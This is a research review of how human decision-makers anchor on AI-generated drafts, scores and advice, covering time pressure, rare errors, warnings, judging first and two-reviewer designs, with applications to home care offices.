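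Risk scores have had better results in child protection than in court. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, concludes that such tools have changed bail and sentencing decisions only modestly, if at all. One possible reason for the difference is that child protection workers know what the caller has just reported, which is important information the software lacks. In the August 2025 version of their paper, Grimon and Mills estimate that teams with the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone. Bail judges may have less to add, or may use what they know badly. The child protection workers in Colorado also decided in groups, which may have helped them notice when a score didn't fit the case.

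### From a score to a written decision

None of these studies gave officials a finished decision to edit. A score of 17 out of 20 is on a different scale from the choice to investigate, so the official still has to turn it into a decision and write the reasons. A draft award of 40 hours supplies the number, the reasons and the wording. In the laboratory, numbers have weaker effects when they are on a different scale from the judgment, and Kentucky judges responded to a recommendation even though they already had the score. Both findings suggest a draft could influence officials more than a score does. However, a draft also gives the official reasons to check, which a bare score lacks.

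A field trial of drafts could use the Dane County design. A home care office would generate a draft for every application and show it to the official in a random half of cases. The difference in how closely final awards matched the visible and hidden drafts would show how much agreement the drafts had caused. Independent readers could make the same comparison for the letters by recording which facts from the file appear in each draft and in the final version.

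The office would also need to know which decisions were right. Experienced officials who had not seen the drafts could decide the same applications separately, and the office could correct any harmful errors they found. Researchers could then study the mistakes that drafts already contain, without planting new ones in real people's cases.

The Kentucky and Polish evidence is a reason to add a second random assignment. In half of the cases with a visible draft, officials would have to give a supervisor written reasons for any change, and in the other half they could change the draft without giving reasons. If most of the draft's influence disappeared when officials didn't have to give reasons, the office would know that its rules were causing the agreement. If the influence remained, the draft itself would be the more likely cause.

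Such a trial would need about 1,000 applications in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in agreement as small as Dane County's. Finding out whether wrong drafts mislead officials would take more applications, because most drafts are right. If one draft in ten is wrong, and seeing a wrong draft reduces correct decisions from 70% to 60%, the office would need about 350 wrong drafts in each group, and therefore about 3,500 applications per group. Detecting a fall from 70% to 40%, as in the earlier example of an office with 1,000 files, would take only about 400 applications in each group.

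## Whether time pressure, workload and rare errors increase reliance

An official with thirty home care files due by the end of the day can't check each draft as thoroughly as one with five. If checking a draft leads reviewers to depart from it, the busier official should stay closer to the draft and leave more of its errors uncorrected.

Two of the explanations of anchoring directly predict that reviewers with less time or attention will adjust less from a draft. In one, reviewers adjust until they reach an acceptable answer. In the other, they stop once another check isn't worth the effort. The theory that an anchor brings matching facts to mind predicts this less clearly because, according to *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist*, that process is relatively automatic, while adjustment takes effort.

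The information view also predicts that time pressure increases reliance, but for a different reason. Hurried reviewers know less about the file, while the draft is as good as before. If a reviewer's own estimate would normally be as precise as the draft and haste halves its precision, the right weight on the draft rises from 0.5 to 0.67. Greater reliance under pressure is therefore a sign of bias only if it exceeds what the reviewer's loss of knowledge would justify.

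### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

The pathology experiment, in which specialists estimated tumour cells first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI help, also tested this prediction. Rosbach and colleagues recruited 25 pathologists, two trainees and one other member of pathology staff, and showed them the same 20 images in both rounds. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a real system with no planted errors. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

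With the system's help, the average error in participants' estimates fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The AI round always came second, so practice may have contributed to the improvement.

Rosbach and colleagues measured the system's influence by modelling each final estimate as a weighted combination of the person's first estimate and the system's. The countdown lowered the weight on the person's own estimate from 0.57 to 0.50 and raised the weight on the system's from 0.41 to 0.48. The researchers did not test the difference between 0.41 and 0.48 directly, but their measure based on absolute distances also rose significantly, from 0.48 to 0.54 (p = 0.017).

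Time pressure did not make participants more likely to abandon a right answer after wrong advice. An answer counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25% tumour cells, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. Participants switched from right to wrong after wrong advice in 19 of 280 cases (7%) with the countdown and in the same number without it. Across both conditions, they made 38 such switches and corrected a wrong answer after right advice 29 times. Switching towards the system therefore led to slightly more wrong answers at the threshold, even though the average error fell.

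The overturned answers were off by an average of 27.8 points under time pressure, compared with 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that pressure made automation bias more severe. But each average comes from only 19 cases, and the errors varied widely, with standard deviations of 21 and 17 points. If the cases are treated as independent, the difference of 8.4 points has a standard error of about 6, so it could easily be due to chance.

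#### What a group without the system would have shown

No group repeated the task without the AI system, so some of the apparent influence may be noise in the first estimates. A pathologist who normally judges an image at 30% might write 20% after a careless first look and return to 30% two weeks later. If the system's estimate is 40%, the move from 20% to 30% looks like a weight of 0.5 on its advice, even if the pathologist ignored it. Such cases would not cancel out, because a competent pathologist and a fairly accurate system will often roughly agree, so correcting a stray first estimate will usually move it towards the system's.

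The same problem affects the comparison between hurried and unhurried estimates. Participants working alone were less accurate with the countdown than without it. If their first estimates were also noisier, the system would appear to have more influence under pressure even if nobody relied on it more. The measure based on absolute distances is also vulnerable, because it counts even random changes from the first estimate as movement.

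The weight on the system's estimate was 0.74 when that estimate was closer to the truth than the person's own, and 0.30 when it was further away. This suggests that pathologists could partly distinguish good advice from bad, but noise probably also accounts for some of the difference. The first group contains many of the cases where the person's first estimate was unusually poor, and some of those people would have improved without help.

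The experiment therefore gives good evidence that average estimates were better with AI support, and weaker evidence that a countdown increases reliance on it. A countdown also differs from a heavy caseload, as Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge. An official with thirty files can spend two minutes on a simple one and save twenty for a difficult one, but a pathologist with ten seconds per image can't move time from one image to another.

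### More seconds to disagree

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), whose student predictions Collins criticised, also tested time pressure. In it, 47 online workers predicted whether students would pass, with 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each prediction. Every worker faced all four limits, in random order, and saw the AI system's prediction alongside the facts about the student.

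When workers had 10 seconds, they disagreed with 48% of the predictions that the researchers had deliberately reversed, compared with 67% when they had 25 seconds. The fitted trend rises about 15 percentage points over the extra 15 seconds, with a 95% interval from roughly 2 to 27. Rastogi and colleagues interpret this as evidence that people use extra time to adjust away from the machine's answer. Workers may also have needed more than 10 seconds to read ten facts about a student, in which case they had less reason to disagree when hurried.

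Extra time made no such difference to the other 28 predictions. About a quarter of these were also wrong, but workers disagreed with only about a tenth of them, however long they had. The reversed predictions had originally been right, so the facts tended to contradict the version that workers saw. The system had made the other errors from the same facts, so the facts may have misled the workers too. A slower review of a home care file will likewise help only if the file contains evidence of the draft's mistake.

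A second experiment with 479 people suggests that lack of time was not the main obstacle to correcting the system's errors. Participants knew three facts about each student that the system didn't, such as weekly study hours. When the system was wrong and had low confidence in its prediction, people working alone for 25 seconds were right 61.8% of the time. Those who also saw the prediction were right only 37.5% of the time with the same 25 seconds, and 36.4% with about 17.5 seconds. Accuracy rose to 43.8% among people who saw the prediction, had 25 seconds and knew that the system's confidence was low.

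People who choose to take longer seem to rely less on the machine, whether it is right or wrong. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) found that when participants took longer, they more often kept a right answer despite wrong advice, but also more often rejected right advice. They chose how long to take, so the extra time may not have caused either result. They may have taken longer because they disagreed with the advice.

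### Matching faces after two seconds

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) asked 129 people whether two photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants answered, saw a simulated recognition system's answer, and answered again. The researchers had told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

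| Viewing time | Accuracy before seeing the system's answer | Accuracy afterwards | Decisions changed | Share of accuracy lost when the system was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% | 31% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% | 45% |
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% | 44% |

People changed more decisions after the shorter viewing times, which Hua and colleagues describe as greater reliance. But participants' first answers were also wrong more often, 37% of the time after 2 seconds compared with 32% after 10. That is a relative increase of about 15%, while changed decisions rose by about 20%. Most of the extra changes could therefore have come from participants disagreeing with the system more often, with little change in how readily they gave way.

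Hua and colleagues had also expected people to accept more of the system's errors under pressure, but the difference was not significant, though the last column of the table suggests one. The system made only two errors at each viewing time, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. An earlier version with easier faces produced the same pattern, but none of the predicted effects was significant despite a large sample.

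Discounting the system's answers was the bigger problem overall. Participants would have scored 92.3% by always accepting them, well above what they achieved at any viewing time. Time pressure made the system's help more valuable, but participants still used it far less than they should have.

### Contrary results and cognitive load

Rosbach and colleagues cite two other studies in which time pressure did not increase reliance. Rieger and Manzey (2022) found that people relied less on automated help when time was short, and Zong and Guo (2022) found that time pressure had no significant effect on anchoring in consumers' price judgments. People may rely less on automated help when hurried because reading a recommendation also takes time. A hurried official might ignore a three-page draft and award the usual number of hours.

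In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, time pressure reduced accuracy from 90.4% to 83.7%, mostly because people missed more targets. Accuracy was slightly lower with an automated aid (86.3%) than without one (88.3%). Time pressure can therefore make an aid more useful only if the aid is good enough, as it was in the face experiment.

Some researchers treat the link between time pressure and reliance as settled. *Offloading Score* (2026) uses it to validate a new measure of how much people rely on AI tools when writing software. Twenty participants had one hour to build a web application and another 20 had four, and the measure was supposed to give the one-hour group higher scores. That result would support the measure only if time pressure does increase reliance, so it can't also be independent proof of the link.

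Cognitive load is a demand on attention from a second task, such as remembering a string of letters while answering a question. Epley and Gilovich argued in *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (2006) that people who adjust from a number they thought of themselves stop once they reach a plausible value, unless they are able and willing to search further. Cognitive load should make them less able to search further.

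Later tests of cognitive load have had mixed results. In *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects*, Röseler, Bögler and colleagues (2024) repeated Epley and Gilovich's experiments in three studies with 657 people. Anchoring was robust, but they found no evidence that load changed it, whether people had generated the anchor or received it. The preregistered experiment in *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, with three times as many participants, found stronger anchoring under load. A small effect that the replications were too small to detect would explain both results.

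Mental tiredness may matter even less. *Does ego depletion reduce judgment adjustment for both internally and externally generated anchors* reports a large preregistered study of ego depletion, a state in which people prefer to avoid mental effort. Depletion did not change the effect of either kind of anchor. Offices therefore have little reason to expect drafts to anchor staff much more strongly when they are tired or distracted. But these experiments used numerical questions with no file to search, and distraction could do more harm when reviewers must read far into a long file to catch an error.

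### Answers that are hard to check

The effort of checking a draft also depends on what it claims and whether it cites a source. An official can confirm a diagnosis in seconds if the letter cites the page of the medical report, even if the drafter spent an hour finding that page in the file. But confirming that someone has "no relevant family support" may mean reading the whole file, although the claim is easy to write.

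Rosbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that the difficulty of verifying an automated system's output contributes to automation bias. Researchers had mostly linked the bias to people doing several tasks at once, but it also appears when people have only one. Distraction can't fully explain those cases, and the difficulty of verification may be another cause.

Harder tasks also increase reliance. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, participants classified shapes with an automated aid. When the task was difficult, they were more likely to ask for help and were more influenced by it. This makes sense if the aid is reliable, because people's own answers to hard questions are less likely to be right.

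In the face experiment, the photographs disappeared before the system answered, so participants couldn't check its answer against them. They could rely only on their memory of the faces and their confidence in their first answer. When the system was wrong, they switched to its answer in 33% of the cases where they had been guessing, 15% where they had said "probably" and 7% where they had said "definitely". When it was right, the figures were 30%, 16% and 7%. Participants switched less often when they were more confident, to about the same degree whether the system was right or wrong.

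For a reviewer who can check, the decision depends on a comparison of costs. A check is worthwhile if

chance that the draft is wrong × chance that the check reveals the error × harm the error would do > cost of the check

Suppose that 10% of drafts are wrong, a five-minute check reveals 80% of errors, and an official is willing to work 100 minutes to prevent one error. The check is then worth eight minutes of the official's time (0.10 × 0.80 × 100), so the official should make it. If the check takes ten minutes because the relevant facts are scattered through the file, it is no longer worthwhile.

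The same calculation shows how a better drafting system can lead to more wrong decisions. If the system improves until only 4% of drafts are wrong, the five-minute check is worth only 3.2 minutes, so the official should stop making it. The share of applicants who receive a wrong decision then doubles, from 2% before the improvement, when the official still checked, to 4% after it, even though the official has used the time well by the office's own valuation of an error.

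### Errors that rarely occur

Few people can calculate whether each check is worthwhile, but they respond to how often checking finds something. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported that people searching images that resembled baggage scans missed a much larger share of the targets when targets were rare, which vision researchers call the low-prevalence effect. Researchers have proposed that after many empty images, people stop searching sooner, want stronger evidence before they report a target, or both.

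The second cause can be good judgment. Suppose a reviewer forms an impression of how suspicious each draft looks. Correct drafts score 0 on average and wrong ones score 2, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The scores overlap, so the reviewer needs a cut-off above which to change the draft. If the share of wrong drafts is p, and a needless change is as bad as a missed error, the cut-off that produces the fewest mistakes is

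cut-off = 1 + ½ ln((1 − p) / p)

The cut-off rises as errors become rarer, because a larger share of the suspicious-looking drafts are correct. The table shows the results for 1,000 drafts.

| Wrong drafts | Share of wrong drafts caught | Wrong drafts missed | Correct drafts changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 84% | 79 | 79 |
| 100 | 46% | 54 | 16 |
| 20 | 17% | 17 | 2 |

More accurate drafts leave fewer errors in total, but the reviewer catches a much smaller share of those that remain. This reviewer is equally attentive throughout, and the catch rate falls from 84% to 17% only because the reviewer has adapted to better drafts. The same fall could be mistaken for growing carelessness.

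If missing an error is nine times as bad as making a needless change, the best cut-off for 100 wrong drafts in 1,000 falls back to 1. The reviewer then catches 84% of the wrong drafts again, but makes about 143 needless changes, up from 16. An office that wants its staff to catch rare errors therefore has to accept many more needless changes, and a manager who criticises every one of them will push the cut-off up.

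If reviewers also skim the drafts, the losses will be greater than the table shows. Skimming makes it harder to tell wrong drafts from correct ones, so even a well-chosen cut-off will produce more mistakes. Time pressure could worsen this, since hurrying the luggage screeners mainly increased their misses.

There is little direct evidence about drafts, and studies of image searches are only indirect evidence because checking a letter against a file is a different task. Hua and colleagues used a realistically low error rate but did not compare it with a higher one. Beck and colleagues found no meaningful effect from varying the accuracy of their first three suggestions, but three is far fewer than the hundreds of sound drafts an official might see between errors.

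If the low-prevalence effect applies to drafts, many of the experiments described so far overstate how well reviewers would catch errors in an office with a good drafting system. The suggestions in the mammography and emissions experiments, for instance, were wrong far more often than such a system's drafts would be.

An office that plants errors to test its reviewers could make the same mistake. If 2% of its drafts are wrong and it plants errors in another 8%, its reviewers will see errors five times as often as usual. In the example above, they would catch 46% of errors during the test, compared with 17% in ordinary work. Keeping the total at 2% would avoid this, but the office would then need 5,000 drafts to test its reviewers on 100 errors.

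## Whether warnings, incentives or judging first reduce the pull

An office can change what it tells reviewers about drafts, what it rewards, and when it shows them the draft. Any of these changes might make reviewers reject more drafts, but that alone is no improvement. In the example office with 1,000 files, reviewers working alone would disagree with the draft in 190. When they see the drafts for these files, they accept 110 of the 120 that are right and 30 of the 70 that are wrong. If a warning lowered both acceptance rates by 10 percentage points, reviewers would avoid 7 errors and make 12 new ones. If both kinds of error do equal harm, a remedy helps this office only if the acceptance rate for wrong drafts falls by more than 1.7 times as many percentage points as the rate for right drafts.

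### Warning people about anchors

In *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996) tested seven versions of a warning in an experiment with 408 students. Students copied an ID number of about 1,930 from a sticky note, said whether it was higher or lower than the number of doctors in the local phone book, and then estimated the number of doctors. A control group that received no ID number estimated 219 on average.

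The warnings told students that a number in someone's head can influence later answers, gave an example and asked them not to let this happen. Some versions added that large numbers push estimates up, while one falsely claimed that they push estimates down. The earliest warnings came before students saw the ID number, and the latest came after they had given an estimate, which they could then revise.

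Every group that saw the ID number gave significantly higher estimates than the control group, whatever warning it received. These groups did not differ significantly from one another, but the warnings probably had some effect. Students who were warned only after giving their estimates had averaged 745, and they then lowered their estimates significantly. Three other groups were told before making the comparison that large numbers push estimates up, and they averaged 487, 501 and 539. If 745 is typical of people without a warning, between 51% and 61% of the effect remained in these three groups, and the weight on the ID number fell from about 0.31 to between 0.16 and 0.19. These figures are rough, because a few very high guesses can shift an average a long way.

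Students who heard the false claim averaged 641, significantly more than the combined average of those three groups. People seem to have corrected in whichever direction the researchers described. An office that wrongly tells its staff that drafts run high could therefore make their awards worse.

Wilson and colleagues argue that people can't remove an influence completely unless they know how large it is, and the warnings gave only its direction. An office that knew both the direction and the size of its drafts' errors could correct the template. Students also thought the ID number affected other people more than themselves. On a scale where 5 meant no influence, they rated its effect on themselves at 5.23 and on others at 5.53. Yet the answers of those who said it had not affected them averaged 365, compared with 219 in the control group.

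Later research on warnings is mixed. *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring* reported that the effects of warnings and incentives depend on whether people think of the anchor themselves or receive it from someone else. When Röseler, Bögler and colleagues repeated this line of work in 2024, they found no evidence that warnings changed anchoring. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, however, found weaker anchoring effects, or none, in studies that tried to counteract the bias. Such attempts include more than warnings, so that average doesn't show that warnings themselves work. It is also compatible with Wilson and colleagues' results, in which warnings may have removed up to half of the effect but clearly didn't eliminate it.

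General warnings are likely to be even less useful for drafted text. Most people who used the slanted writing assistant in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment did not notice its bias. If they had been told that suggestions can influence them, they still would not have known the direction or size of that bias.

None of this shows whether warnings would help an office overall. The ID number was uninformative, so any move away from it was an improvement. If drafts are usually right, the same caution could lead reviewers to reject good ones.

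#### Prizes for accuracy

Wilson and colleagues tested incentives in a separate experiment with 58 students. They offered dinner for two at a local restaurant for the most accurate answer to one question. For some students this was the question about doctors, and for the others it was a later question about varieties of rice. The anchor strongly affected estimates of the number of doctors in both groups, and the prize did not detectably weaken this effect. But only 22 of the students saw an anchor, so the experiment could have missed a substantial reduction.

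The students in the warning experiment could not win anything, so the two experiments don't show what a warning and a prize would do together. Simmons and colleagues found that a prize helped only people who knew which way to adjust, which suggests the combination might work better than either alone. The bonus in Beck and colleagues' emissions experiment made no meaningful difference.

### Arguing against the number

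In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) tested a more specific instruction, "considering the opposite", which asks people to think of reasons why the anchor might be wrong.

An experimenter drove a ten-year-old Opel to garages and dealerships and asked 60 mechanics and dealers whether a dent was worth repairing. All had more than five years' experience. He gave them the car's age and mileage, let them inspect it, and mentioned that he thought it should sell for about 2,800 or 5,000 marks. The experts said whether this was too high or too low, then estimated the car's value. Before half of them gave their estimate, the experimenter said that a friend thought the figure too high (or, for the low figure, too low) and asked what argued against it. The average estimates, in marks, were:

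| | No arguments requested | Arguments against the figure |
|---|---|---|
| After hearing 5,000 | 3,563 | 3,130 |
| After hearing 2,800 | 2,520 | 2,783 |
| Gap | 1,043 | 347 |
| Anchoring index | 0.47 | 0.16 |

Asking for arguments reduced the gap by two-thirds, a statistically significant change. The remaining gap was only borderline significant, but with 15 experts in each group, the experiment was too small to show that the effect had disappeared.

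The theory of selective accessibility predicts this result. If the figure of 5,000 makes an expert think mainly of the car's good points, asking for counter-arguments should bring the rust and the mileage back to mind. But that theory is in doubt, and the method could work for other reasons. The experts could tell from the question which way to adjust, which Simmons and colleagues consider important. The friend's remark was also a second opinion, so experts who moved away from the owner's figure may have been responding reasonably to new information.

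A second experiment left out the friend's remark and described the anchors as random. Mussweiler and Strack asked 31 students to estimate political probabilities, such as the chance that Chancellor Helmut Kohl would win the next German election, after comparing them with 20% or 80%. Some students first listed three arguments that the event would happen, some listed three that it would not, and others listed none. The arguments moved estimates up or down by about half a standard deviation. They had no significant effect on the gap between estimates made after the high and low anchors, although the experiment was too small to rule out an effect.

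Considering the opposite may therefore work by pushing the estimate in the opposite direction from the anchor. This helps if the draft is wrong, but it could push a reviewer away from a draft that is right. Mussweiler and Strack acknowledge that the method can distort an accurate judgment, but their experiments did not measure how often this would happen. An office could ask for one reason why 40 hours might be too many and one why it might be too few. That would avoid pushing every award in the same direction, but it might do less to correct a draft that is far too high.

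### Judging before seeing the draft

Judging first is a more direct remedy, because the reviewer forms an opinion before a draft can influence it. In an essay for *Time*, Doraiswamy and Benioff recommend that radiologists read brain scans themselves before consulting an AI tool that looks for swelling and small bleeds. A team at Duke University had found that the tool helped experts spot them but also raised false alarms. The false alarms are a good reason for caution, but only a comparison of the two orders can show whether reading the scan first helps.

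*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) made that comparison with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and said whether each of 33 possible findings was present. Eleven saw the AI system's answers along with the image. The other eight recorded their own diagnoses first, then saw the AI's answers and could revise. The researchers judged accuracy by the majority opinion of 10 to 13 radiologists who had labelled the images earlier.

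| | AI shown at once | AI shown after own diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis agreed with the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Radiologist reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right (clearer findings only) | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong (clearer findings only) | 62% | 66% |

The agreement rates look similar because most findings were absent and easy to rule out. The AI flagged a finding with a red triangle when its confidence reached 60%, which allows a more sensitive test. Findings just above and just below that level should be about equally likely to be present, so a sudden jump there in how often radiologists reported them suggests that they were following the triangle. The jump was 24 percentage points among radiologists who saw the AI's answers from the start and 11 among those who judged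 first. The triangle may not account for all 11 points, because those who judged first rarely changed a diagnosis after seeing it.

Judging first therefore seems to have reduced overreliance but increased underreliance. If the AI was right on 94% of the clearer findings, as it was overall, the rates in the table imply that judging first would lose about 19 correct answers per 1,000 findings and gain about 2. A small drop in accuracy when the AI is right can easily outweigh a larger gain when it is wrong, because it is right far more often. Both differences in accuracy could be due to chance.

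The radiologists who judged first changed only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses, and kept their own answer in about 95% of the cases where they had disagreed with the AI. Each finding was either present or absent, so one side was right in every disagreement. The overall figures imply that the AI was right in about two-thirds of the disagreements that remained. These radiologists gave the AI too little weight, as the discounting view predicts.

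Radiologists who judged first and those who saw the AI's answers at once both averaged about 190 seconds per image, but individual speeds varied so much that the study could have missed a difference. When radiologists reported a finding that the AI had not flagged, those who saw its answers at once wanted a colleague's opinion 11% of the time, compared with 6% for those who judged first. The radiologists who judged first may have taken the disagreement less seriously because they had already committed to an answer. They also found the AI useful for fewer images (17% compared with 36%), although this difference was not statistically significant.

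Fogliato and colleagues describe mixed results from earlier experiments with non-experts. In one, answering before seeing advice made people's predictions slightly more accurate. In another, the order made no detectable difference. In a third, which Buçinca and colleagues published in 2021, people relied less on wrong advice when they answered first.

#### Doctors who compared notes with a language model

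Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested the effect of judging first in medical diagnosis. They gave 70 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before giving their own. The other group first answered with ordinary resources such as Google and medical databases, then consulted the AI and revised or kept their answers. The AI could also compare the two sets of answers and comment on each diagnosis.

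Doctors who judged first scored 75% before consulting the AI and 82% afterwards. Those who saw the AI's answers first scored 85%, which was 3.0 points above the judge-first group's later score after adjustment (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's answers first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points.

The AI alone scored 87%, so doctors who followed it closely would tend to do well. The trial therefore supports the information view's claim that relying on good advice helps, but its overall scores can't show which order protects better against bad advice.

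Judging first took 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for the other order. This 57-second difference was not statistically significant, but it rose to 92 seconds and became significant when Everett and colleagues left out six participants who had not followed the instructions. All six were in the group that judged first, so leaving them out made the groups less comparable.

These doctors were much more willing to revise than the veterinary radiologists. After they consulted the AI, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The format of the AI's feedback may explain the difference, because the radiologists saw only a yes-or-no answer and a confidence score for each finding, while the doctors received comments on their reasoning. People who judge first may be more willing to revise when the disagreement comes with reasons.

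However, the AI's second opinion was not independent, because doctors pasted their own answers into the system along with the case, and these influenced the AI despite instructions to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI had received them, and only 3% of the time when it had not. An office that uses judging first should therefore generate the draft without the reviewer's answer and keep the draft hidden until the reviewer has finished.

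#### Whether experts cling to their first scores

*Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* examined the main risk of judging first, that reviewers will become attached to their own answers. Its 108 participants were computer science researchers, mostly doctoral students. Each scored the same invented paper as if for a conference. An animation showed the invented paper's main result, but for half of the participants it was frozen on the first frame, which showed a much weaker result. After this group submitted their scores, the experimenter blamed a technical fault, asked them to reload the page and let them revise their scores. The other half saw the working animation from the start.

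The researchers blamed the software so participants would have no reason to penalise the paper's authors for the mistake. If reviewers anchor on their first scores, their revised scores should be lower than those of the group that saw the full result from the start.

| Average score | Frozen animation | Revised after reloading | Working animation from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (1 to 10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
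| Quality of evidence (1 to 4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

The revisions closed three-quarters of the gap in overall scores and all of the gap in the scores for evidence. Neither revised score differed significantly from the comparison group's, so the experiment gave no significant evidence of anchoring.

The result for the overall score is only weak evidence against anchoring. Without anchoring, a random score from the comparison group should beat a random revised score 50% of the time, counting ties as half. The estimate was 50%, with a 95% interval from 40% to 61%. But the figure for the unrevised scores was 59%, which is inside that interval, so the result can't rule out that reviewers stuck completely to their original overall scores. The evidence score is more informative, because its figure fell from 64% before revision to 49% after, and the interval for the revised scores ends at 59%,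 below the unrevised figure.

The experiment also made revision easy. The new information was a fact, nobody had misjudged anything, and an experimenter was waiting on a video call. But a reviewer who has written down 20 hours and then reads a colleague's case for 40 has to weigh two opinions, and the reviewer's own may be right.

### Making people stop and check

Some researchers have tried to make people think before they accept advice, without requiring them to write an answer. In this approach, called cognitive forcing, a system might show its suggestion only on request, or load it slowly so that the user has time to form an opinion. According to Fogliato and colleagues' summary of the research, which includes Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, cognitive forcing improved performance and reduced reliance on the advice, but took more time. It also lowered people's trust in AI assistants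 and their willingness to work with them.

Better performance suggests that the gain from rejecting bad advice exceeded any loss from rejecting good advice. But that balance depends on how often the advice is wrong, so a method that improves performance with an unreliable system could worsen it with a reliable one. In Rastogi and colleagues' second experiment, the gain and the loss were roughly equal. The fall in trust also matters if reviewers can ignore the drafts.

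Forcing gives people a reason to pause, but it doesn't tell them where to look. Explanations could do that if they make a draft easier to check, not just more convincing. Unlike a general warning, they might then reduce both kinds of error by helping reviewers tell right drafts from wrong ones. In the experiments described earlier, however, explanations mostly raised agreement with right advice without helping people reject wrong advice.

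In the earlier example, with 10% of drafts wrong, a ten-minute check was not worth an official's time. If page numbers in the draft cut the check to three minutes, it would be worthwhile as long as at least 3.75% of drafts were wrong.

Citations help officials check only what the draft contains. An official can follow every page reference to the applicant's falls and still miss the daughter next door, because the draft never mentions her. Page numbers might increase reliance on such a draft, since every fact the official checks will turn out to be true. The draft could make omissions easier to find by listing the documents it did not use or the questions the file left unanswered.

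### Showing the draft to one of two reviewers

If two people review each file, the office can give the draft to both, one or neither. Gans (2026), in *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review*, uses an economic model to study this choice for journals whose reviewers might receive an AI-written assessment of a manuscript. The assessment can improve a reviewer's work, but if both reviewers see it, they may repeat the same mistakes and miss the same problems. Giving it to only one can provide that help while keeping the other reviewer's opinion independent.

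The office's 1,000 files can illustrate Gans's argument. Reviewers who see the draft make errors in 60 of the 100 files with a wrong draft and 10 of the 900 with a right one. Reviewers who don't see it make errors in 30 and 120, respectively. Suppose two people review each file separately, and their errors are independent within each of these two groups of files.

| Who sees the draft | Files in which both reviewers are wrong | Files in which they disagree |
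|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25 | 250 |
| One | 19 | 181 |
| Both | 36 | 68 |

Giving the draft to only one reviewer leaves the fewest files in which both reviewers are wrong and nobody notices. But someone has to settle 181 disagreements, compared with 68 when both reviewers see the draft. If a third official always settled them correctly, the office would make 19 errors, compared with 36 if both reviewers saw the draft. If that official were right less than about 85% of the time, showing the draft to both reviewers would produce fewer errors.

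In this example, giving the draft to only one reviewer reduces shared overreliance without much underreliance, because when the draft is right, the reviewer who has it usually catches the other's mistakes. The result depends on the second reviewer working without AI help, and some reviewers in Kim and colleagues' conference experiment broke a ban on it. Gans argues that when reviewers already use private tools that make similar errors, letting journals share an assessment can improve reviewing, though giving it to only one reviewer may still work best.

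According to Gans, an assessment that arrives after the reviews can also affect them if reviewers know beforehand which issues it will cover. A home care official who expects the draft to check the medical evidence might concentrate on the family's circumstances. That could be a sensible way to divide the work, but if the official trusts the draft too much, it could mean that no person reviews the medical evidence.

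Gans's results come from a model whose assumptions may not hold at a particular journal or office. He proposes that journals randomly vary how many reviewers receive the assessment and compare how often the reviewers disagree, a test that doesn't require knowing each manuscript's true quality. An office could do the same with drafts. If reviewers disagreed less when both saw the draft, that would show the draft was making their decisions more alike, but the office would still need to check a sample of files to see whether those decisions were correct.
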